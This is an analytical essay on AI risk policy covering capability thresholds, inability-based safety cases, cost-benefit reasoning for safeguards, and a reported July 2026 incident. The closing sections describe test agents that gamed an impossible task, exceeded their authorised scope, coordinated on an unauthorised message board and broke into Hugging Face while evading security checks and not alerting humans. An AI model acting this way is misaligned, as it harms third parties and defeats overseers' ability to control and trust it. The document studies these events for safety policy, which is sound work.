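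In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They generally oppose such interventions, but they regard chip controls as modest and accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so they conclude that restrictions would soon stop working and that resilience is the urgent priority.

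A few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair the systems that attackers would target. A software company might fix a flaw in that time, but a small hospital with no security staff probably would not. Resilience takes money and coordination among many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the United States government has been poor at providing either. If it does not improve, they expect that officials will have to impose harsher and less effective restrictions. Resilience, the policy they prefer, is therefore better than nonproliferation only if governments carry it out.

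Some people who reject the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's view still support resilience. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with past technologies, but that their policy conclusions may be correct because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. RAND compares resilience against AI risks to civil defence and to preparations for terrorism after 2001, and says that individuals, firms and local governments can all contribute. People can also oppose extraordinary restrictions and still support regulating harms that AI already causes. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell observes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on matters such as deepfakes and misinformation.

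### The agreement with the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. The teams behind the two works disagree completely about premise 4. In November 2025, five of their members and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft, listed the teams' shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

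They defined "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, coordinate and work on their own at least as well as the best people. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but that the result would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade. They thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. They also thought that models might soon outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

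Their policy agreements begin with the statement that nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems. Developers should therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. No current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine those models during and at the end of training. Governments should employ people who can follow the technology and watch for any company secretly making very rapid progress.

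This agreement is evidence that people can support oversight without first settling what AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor can support audits because products fail and companies hide it, while the *AI 2027* group can support them because they fear a superintelligence. But the agreement leaves out the hardest measures. It contains no mention of licences, no authority to block a release and no position on open-weight models. Even the agreed measures had made little progress in Washington by May 2026, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers.

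The groups' demands overlap, although they start from different harms:

| Group | Harm they start from | Safeguards they want | What they oppose or distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Unreliable models with wide access, and criminals who use them | A pause in 2023; later, curtailing language models until something better exists | Reliance on guardrails inside the model |
| Bender, Gebru and colleagues | What companies already do to workers, data and public information | Disclosure, clear labels on synthetic media, accountability for outputs | Policy based on imagined powerful minds |
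| Raji and colleagues | Products that don't work | Evidence that a product works, consumer protection, product liability | Sellers' claims |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power | Control outside the model, resilience, transparency, company liability | Most forms of nonproliferation |
| Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group | Misaligned systems and secret rapid progress | Audits, disclosure, government expertise, no AI control of critical systems | Alignment as the only defence |

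### Whether these safeguards cover catastrophe

A critic could object that such measures address invented citations and wrongly stopped benefits but not a pandemic or a wrecked power grid, and this is true of several of them. A law that makes sellers prove their product works does not stop criminals from using a product that works. Labels on synthetic images won't stop a cyberattack. Liability deters least when the damage would be too large for any company to pay.

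Isolating an agent guards against deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They also say that neither control nor alignment helps against a malicious user, who can run a model with no restrictions.

Resilience measures have to cover catastrophic attacks as well as ordinary harm. Screening DNA orders, for example, makes a biological attack harder whether the attacker learned the method from a model, a textbook or a colleague. But this protection is incomplete, because screening works only if suppliers take part and can recognise a dangerous sequence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online. That is a good reason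 to guard the materials, but models would still need safeguards if they could give a novice help that the internet does not.

The remaining gap concerns systems much more capable than today's. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, denies that control is enough without alignment. In the joint statement, the same group accepts outside controls for weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A circuit breaker works only while the system can't get around it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that systems will become much more capable than people using AI. If they are wrong, the safeguards they favour may not be sufficient.

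They partly allow for this by asking governments to be ready to change course. If the evidence changed, officials could tighten an audit requirement or cut off an agent's network access fairly quickly. This readiness gives much less protection once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

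## The case for matching safeguards to tested capability

AI developers and government testers have adopted a disciplined form of the argument against safeguards. If tests show that a model can't do a specific dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a nerve agent, its safeguards against that thing may be lighter. This reasoning is as valid as the original argument's, but it concerns one dangerous ability instead of higher-level capabilities in general, and someone has to show that the model lacks that ability.

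OpenAI long relied on this reasoning. It wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. Its tests had found that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A sceptic who said in 2024 that language models were too limited to help cause a catastrophe therefore agreed with one of the companies that made them.

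Testers record whether a model completes the task, not how. A model could therefore fail to qualify for lighter safeguards even if it only extrapolates from its training data, as the Bath and Darmstadt researchers believe models do.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A model doesn't reach this threshold by repeating what a search engine would have found, which answers the objection that the information is already in libraries. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop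 a highly dangerous new threat, or can use laboratory equipment to complete the whole process of making one without human intervention.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. It also requires them during the development of a Critical model, because such a model could do great damage before release.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new weapon. Another threshold covers the automation of research, and the last covers AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could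 sabotage the work people rely on them for. Anthropic wants developers to argue that their systems won't sabotage this work, and accepts that the argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions on what the systems can do, and evidence about how they tend to behave.

In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to address risks in proportion to their severity and applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the change, a model that reaches a tracked level gets proportionate assessment and protections before it reaches the critical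 one. This is better than having a single threshold, because models just below and just above a threshold pose nearly the same risk.

Thresholds cover only the dangers that someone has defined. OpenAI tracks an ability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this confines the framework to specific, named things that might go wrong. Some limit is unavoidable because nobody can test for a danger without describing it. But a model below every threshold has only passed a list of tests, and that list may be incomplete. The list also leaves out the smaller harms of unreliable products.

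Matching safeguards to capability also works only if developers strengthen them when a model crosses a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still commits to delaying a model able to automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI likewise allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase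 the overall risk and that OpenAI announces it publicly.

The worry about competitors is reasonable, but these exceptions weaken the bargain. People who accept light safeguards below a capability threshold do so because they expect heavier ones above it, and developers have kept some freedom not to add them.

### How an inability argument works

An inability argument is a safety case based on what a system cannot do. Engineers in other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and describes them as documents that engineers maintain from the start of a system's development until they decommission it.

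The most detailed public example for AI is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which shows how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The paper was a collaboration between the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

The developer starts by specifying the harm. "Cyber risk" is too vague to test, so Goemans and colleagues describe scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technically minded person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. They recommend testing the easiest harmful scenarios first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

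The developer next breaks the scenario into proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and the template has a set of tasks for each. The tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. They are easy to score because the model either finds the string or doesn't.

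The score means little without a comparison, so Goemans and colleagues use the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", one level above the person in the scenario. With the model's help, that person must not reach an apprentice's level. Ideally, the developer measures how well real non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search, although volunteers may be less determined than criminals.

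Testers then have to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, connect it to software that lets it work through long tasks, and train it further on examples of success. They stop when more effort brings little improvement and no known technique would predictably bring a large one. Independent reviewers should then read the records, including transcripts of individual attempts. OpenAI also tests versions of its models that almost never refuse on safety grounds, because a refusal would look like inability. Models may underperform in tests, so a low score doesn't always mean low ability.

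Even good testers won't find every elicitation technique. An attacker may have better software, or a government may have a private collection of security flaws to train the model on. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people could get from the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest leaving a margin by setting the danger threshold low enough that a model can do somewhat better in the world than in the test without becoming dangerous.

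Some invented figures show how a margin works. Suppose apprentices solve 40 per cent of the tasks, and the model solves 22 per cent after the testers' best efforts. The testers estimate that a skilled attacker could raise its score by half, to 33 per cent, which is still below the apprentices' level. In general, the argument holds while

S × g < T

where S is the model's score, g is the factor by which others might improve on the testers' elicitation, and T is the score that marks danger. If better tools then raise the attacker's result by 5 per cent each month, it goes from 33 to 40 in just under four months. The testers should repeat the test before then, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

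Goemans and colleagues ask for written procedures for revising the argument when circumstances change and for taking the system offline in an emergency. Setting a fixed date for retesting also protects against changes that nobody notices. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. OpenAI may retest an existing model if it plans to let customers train the model further or to release its parameters.

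These practices are far from universal. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found provisions on accountability in 12 policies, on how often to test in nine, and on elicitation in only seven. If testers haven't tried seriously to elicit a capability, their failure to observe it is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

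The template describes several ways the argument can fail. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model happens to do badly. Security agencies keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of scenarios may have gaps. Nobody can list wholly new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on monitoring, which may catch them too late. A model can't be recalled once its parameters are published, so the original argument has to cover a much longer period.

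Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the safety argument as either true or false, and suggest that later work could attach probabilities. If a conclusion depends on eight independent claims and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, it can be only 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, sure that all of them are true. If one claim is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, although a catastrophe wouldn't necessarily follow.

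### When inability could not be shown

Matching safeguards to tested capability can mean adding safeguards even when tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, but it treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold.

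Both decisions put the burden of proof on the claim of inability, as the more plausible version of premise 1 does.

Astra, an unreleased model, was a harder case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical in this area if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI moved tests of its more capable models into more isolated environments, monitored everything Astra did as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter security requirements.

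By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded from its tests that Astra was its first Critical model. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have met those flaws in its training data, the company built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Security experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control.

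Because OpenAI took the precaution in August instead of waiting for proof, it had 25 more days of stricter controls. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research and estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Both claims come from the company, which has an interest in appearing careful, but they still support the sceptics' point that an unnecessary safeguard wastes resources.

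It is less clear that OpenAI did all that its framework required. The 2025 text called for the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its training, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August. One could defend this because OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. But if the rule applies only after classification, a company has a reason to delay classifying its models.

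Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to do harm, it has to show that its safeguards work, which is more difficult. In a test of requests designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

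1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate software to screen for abuse and sets stricter limits on suspicious accounts. Still, these layers aren't needed to block something a model can't do, because no prompt can make the model do it. This is a good reason to value sound arguments that a model lacks an ability, and to notice when they can no longer be made.

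OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the attack its agents carried out on Hugging Face in July showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. The company now uses safety cases, trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and then to public release.

### A laboratory trial with a null result

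A biology experiment gives the sceptics better evidence than any of these company decisions. Models had been outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory procedure, and many people inferred that they could help a novice make a pathogen. Those tests leave out manual skill, and they don't show whether a novice would know what to ask or could use the answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on a series of laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. This was the largest public randomised trial on the question in a physical laboratory. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned which participants had been in which group, so they could not choose a method to suit the results.

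Of the participants with access to models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The groups were about the same size, so these rates correspond to roughly four and five people.

This result supports the limited conclusion that access to the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, and that high scores on written tests had exaggerated the practical danger. Anyone who warned at the time that such scores proved little about real weapons was right. The result also suggests that OpenAI's precaution with ChatGPT agent in summer 2025 may have guarded against a fairly small benefit to novices. The precaution was still reasonable, because the trial's results did not appear until seven months later.

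The numbers are too small to exclude a meaningful effect. For groups of 77 and 76, the usual approximation gives a standard error of

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with models to about 6 points better. The upper end would nearly double the success rate, from 6.6 to about 13 per cent. The approximation is rough with so few successes, but a more exact method would not make the uncertainty go away. Participants with models also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin.

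The trial also can't show what a trained biologist could do with a model's help, or what novices could do with the models of late 2026. Its participants didn't want to hurt anyone, and a determined attacker might work longer than they did. As an inability argument, the trial covers one named harm for one class of user, and its date for retesting has passed. A legislator could fairly cite it against a claim that the models of 2025 had put biological weapons within everyone's reach, but it gives much less support to a decision to stop testing newer models.

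### Preparing for a small chance of being wrong

Marcus offers a reason to prepare that doesn't depend on any test. His *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* replies to a journalist who had treated him as a source of false comfort about AI. He would bet a lot that language models were reaching diminishing returns, with extra data and computing power improving them less and less, but he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argues that even a 5 per cent chance that he is mistaken would be enough reason to start preparing immediately. He wants a global treaty, and treaties tend to take a decade. He also expects any slowdown to end eventually.

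Marcus thinks premise 4 is probably true, at least for the next few years, and refuses to rely on it. People reason in this way when they insure a house that will probably never burn down. The usual way to make the reasoning precise is to compare the expected loss that a safeguard prevents with what the safeguard costs. It is worth having if

p × L × s > C

where p is the chance of the harm without the safeguard, L is the size of the loss, s is the share of the expected loss that the safeguard prevents, and C is its cost.

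The 5 per cent is not p. It is the chance that models keep improving quickly, and a catastrophe would still have to follow. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe in that case is 10 per cent. Then p is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent. Let the loss be $500 billion, in line with OpenAI's definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a safeguard prevents 40 per cent of the expected loss, it saves $1 billion on average. At a cost of $400 million it is well worth having. Other inputs give other answers:

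| Case | Chance of harm | Loss | Share prevented | Expected saving | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5% | $500 billion | 40% | $1 billion | $400 million | Yes |
| Chance that the sceptic is wrong is 1%, not 5% | 0.1% | $500 billion | 40% | $200 million | $400 million | No |
| Safeguard works poorly | 0.5% | $500 billion | 10% | $250 million | $400 million | No |
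| Safeguard delays useful products | 0.5% | $500 billion | 40% | $1 billion | $2 billion | No |
| Same delay, much larger loss | 0.5% | $5 trillion | 40% | $10 billion | $2 billion | Yes |

So a small chance of being wrong justifies some preparation, but not every proposed measure. LeCun's objections that early rules would be badly designed and would burden small companies amount to claims that s is low and C is high. Those claims can be correct even if he is too confident about capability.

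With the same starting figures, testing a model before adding a safeguard can save money. Putting the safeguard on every model costs $400 million per model. If a test costs $10 million and fails to rule out the dangerous ability in one model in ten, testing first costs an average of $50 million per model ($10 million plus a tenth of $400 million), a saving of $350 million. The developer has to weigh this saving against the harm from dangerous models that pass the test. If the test misses a share m of the danger, the expected loss rises by m × $1 billion, so testing first is cheaper only if m is below 35 per cent. With weak elicitation, m could easily be higher, and the developer would then do better to put the safeguard on every model.

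The method becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If someone counts human extinction as an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero justifies any amount of spending to prevent it, and the comparison can no longer guide decisions. The same calculation would require huge spending on defences against an alien invasion.

### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments don't worry much about aliens. Governments have to set priorities, and putting a number on a speculative danger can make it look better understood than it is. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of past cases, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no agreed theory to calculate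 from, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on events that have never happened.

This objection applies to the illustration above, because nobody measured the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and an official who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing 1 per cent or 30. Marcus's 5 per cent is also unmeasured, and he uses it as an example of a chance small enough to satisfy a confident sceptic.

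One answer is to turn the calculation round. Instead of asking for the probability, an official can ask how high it would have to be for the safeguard to be worth its cost:

p* = C / (L × s)

With the starting figures, the break-even chance is $400 million divided by $200 billion, or 0.2 per cent. The official then only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that. For a cheap measure, such as testing, the break-even chance may be so low that people who disagree widely about the risk can all support it, while for an expensive one, such as a ban on publishing models, it may be so high that only the most worried people would.

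Declining to act also depends on a judgement about the risk. A government that accepts the figures for loss, effectiveness and cost but rejects the safeguard is behaving as if the chance were below 0.2 per cent. The objection that nobody can know the chance is 5 per cent applies equally to this lower estimate.

This reply is limited because the size of the loss and the effectiveness of the safeguard are also uncertain, so the break-even figure can be as uncertain as the probability it replaces. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that some restrictions would make catastrophe more likely, for instance by concentrating reliance on a few models. In that case s is negative, and no probability would be high enough to justify the restriction. Their objection is therefore strongest against costly measures justified mainly by an estimate of the chance of extinction, and much weaker against the kind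 of preparation they recommend because it would help in any future.

Probabilities are also just one way to deal with uncertainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available but encourages policymakers to ask for more than a single probability. Goemans and colleagues' template similarly states the acceptable level of cyber risk in words, because they thought that nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk. A developer can use their method without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but it needs to know whether its model can do the tasks that an attacker would need help with, how large a margin remains, and how soon those answers will be out of date.

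## Whether serious harm requires reasoning or intent

According to premise 2, serious harm requires higher-level capabilities such as planning and pursuing goals, but a developer can test for a dangerous ability without deciding whether its model reasons. Much of the dispute over this premise is about whether a system must plan in some deep sense or only behave as if it does.

### Real planning and simulated planning

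There is a good case for thinking that large-scale harm needs real planning. A catastrophe would probably take many steps, and other people would try to stop it. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and a system gets each one right nine times in ten. Its chance of completing them all is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

A human attacker who fails at one step can think of another method because she understands the attack's purpose. On the view that serious harm requires reasoning and intent, a system that only continues familiar patterns will eventually meet an obstacle unlike anything in its training data, and a system without goals has nothing to make it keep trying after that.

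*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) discusses two academic versions of this doubt. Felin and Holweg distinguish computation, which relates inputs to outputs, from causal reasoning, in which people use a theory of how the world works to rule out what can't happen. A language model has no experience from which to build such a theory, so it may confuse situations that merely look alike. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that recreating human-level thinking by computation would require impossibly large resources.

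Kempt, a philosopher, and Lavie, a specialist in language technology, accept that models lack grounding in the world but argue that they can still reason. In their view, reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information, and it can be purely behavioural. A reasoning model builds each step on the last and can correct itself. Understanding helps but isn't required, just as people use rules of thumb without knowing why they work. Kempt and Lavie call this "simulated reasoning" and admit that it is brittle, since one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

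Recovering from a failed step doesn't obviously require understanding either. If the system can tell that a step has failed and try it up to three times, with the same chance each time, its success rate per step rises from 0.9 to 0.999. The chance of completing all 30 steps becomes

0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.97

The calculation shows that the number of steps alone doesn't rule out a catastrophe caused by a system without understanding. It doesn't show that such a system could cause one, because real attempts aren't independent and a failed one may alert the defenders.

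When a model's output contains a command to delete a database and the harness runs it, the data is lost, whichever process produced the command. This is true even if, as the opposing view holds, apparent strategy is only a pattern brought out by a prompt. Bonial and colleagues explain the performance of text-only models this way, as context-directed extrapolation. They don't extend the explanation to agents, but someone could, and it may well be correct. If it is, we can explain what an agent does without attributing intent to it.

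Investigators can establish that harm happened without knowing what caused an agent to misbehave, but a developer who misunderstands the cause may fix the wrong thing and fail to prevent the next incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning encouraged an agent's misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause.

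Kempt and Lavie also argue that a plan can get out of control without malice or a hidden agenda. A system that concentrates only on its task might complete it at the expense of everything else. This was a familiar thought experiment for years, but in July 2026 a real case involving OpenAI's agents resembled it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of its agents in separate sandboxes to test how well they could exploit known software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

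The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. The agents accessed several private database records and code repositories and shared them on the board. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

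The attack grew out of an effort to cheat on the test. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, a fault they did not intend. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. Within hours they could produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the answer.

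Both sides of the dispute can cite this history. The agents divided up the work, and one passed its notes to a successor that issued hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gain information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But hundreds of agents were trying to get round an obstacle that didn't exist, and many had no clear account of how breaking into Hugging Face would help. Some confidently predicted, from very little evidence, when their software would next reset, and were wrong. A supporter of context-directed extrapolation could say that the agents were reproducing patterns of teamwork and hacking from their training data, sometimes in situations where they didn't apply.

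The investigators used an AI system to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the sorting in detail.

| Reason found in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
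| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons is a wish to harm Hugging Face, but there is good evidence that the agents broke a limit they had represented correctly. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the break-in was outside the intended scope but went ahead because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none did.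 Agents often wrote about evading automatic security checks, but rarely about evading people.

Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what produced the behaviour. Kempt and Lavie cite an experiment in which meaningless filler helped a model as much as written-out steps did, so the text may leave out part of the computation. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) emphasises a further weakness in the investigation. The three investigators had far more material than they could read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

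These doubts affect conclusions about motive much more than the conclusion that harm occurred. Wijk and colleagues write that agents "believed" and "wanted" things. A reader who objects to those words can replace them with descriptions of what the agents wrote and did, but Hugging Face still lost control of private data.

### LeCun's interpretation

LeCun blames the incident on the badly designed sandboxes and poor human oversight, rather than on rogue machines. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini.

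The investigators' findings support much of this. OpenAI had told its agents to break into software and had unknowingly given many of them impossible tasks. It had also deliberately turned off the filters that normally block GPT-5.6 Sol from dangerous cyber work, and Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. The agents communicated through software that was not designed to keep users apart.

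OpenAI also had warnings. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 26 June one of them gained administrator access to the same internal software, and on 4 July the agents' heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and installed a fresh copy of the software, then approved a restart on 7 July. The next day, agents were communicating through the new copy. The attack would probably not have happened in the same form if the company had kept the agents apart before restarting, or if someone had been watching the message traffic.

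However, "exactly" is too strong, because the agents broke a rule while pursuing the result that the test appeared to reward. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw and stated that any other approach would fail. A weaker version of LeCun's point still holds, because the agents' behavior doesn't require a goal beyond passing the test. Messages from other agents may also have worked as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why so many followed the requests on the board.

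The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a similar argument about intent. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints Seth's reply to a podcaster who had described the agents as a series of secret civilisations. Seth writes that agents don't feel, want or sacrifice anything, and compares an agent running its code to water flowing downhill. He worries that talk of dying and desperate agents distracts from lax sandboxing. Philosophers have not settled whether agents can feel or want things, as confident as Seth is that they can't, but his concern about sandboxing doesn't depend on the answer.

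Engineers build dams because water has no intentions to appeal to. If AI agents also have no intentions, a company can't rely on good intentions to keep them inside a sandbox. It has to rely on how it trained them, the sandbox itself and the people monitoring them. LeCun's interpretation therefore removes the machine's intent from the explanation and makes containment and oversight more important. Calling an incident preventable also implies that somebody could have prevented it, which raises the question of who should be required to prevent such incidents.

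Scott Bessent, the United States Treasury Secretary, called the break-in by OpenAI's agents the "responsibility of OpenAI management". *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, a column in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, says that he and LeCun share a diagnosis but draw opposite conclusions, since LeCun infers that there is nothing to fear and Bessent that companies must answer for what happened. The two conclusions are compatible, because a person can be unworried about extinction and still want a company to answer for a break-in by its agents. LeCun's diagnosis doesn't show that the duty should be legal, since companies might improve their sandboxes voluntarily or under threat of lawsuits, but it also doesn't support the idea that the sandboxes are unnecessary.

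It may also make the engineering sound easier than it is. A sandbox for ordinary software mainly has to withstand foreseeable errors, while OpenAI's had to withstand thousands of agents that were all looking for a way to pass an impossible test. If each of n agents independently has a chance p of finding a gap, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20,000 agents has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 per cent, although any particular agent is almost certain to fail. If the agents can communicate, they can all use what one discovers. Large numbers can therefore partly substitute for individual skill, which is another reason to doubt that harm on this scale requires a very capable planner. This also supports LeCun's remedy in one respect, because preventing the agents from communicating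 confines a discovery to the agent that made it.

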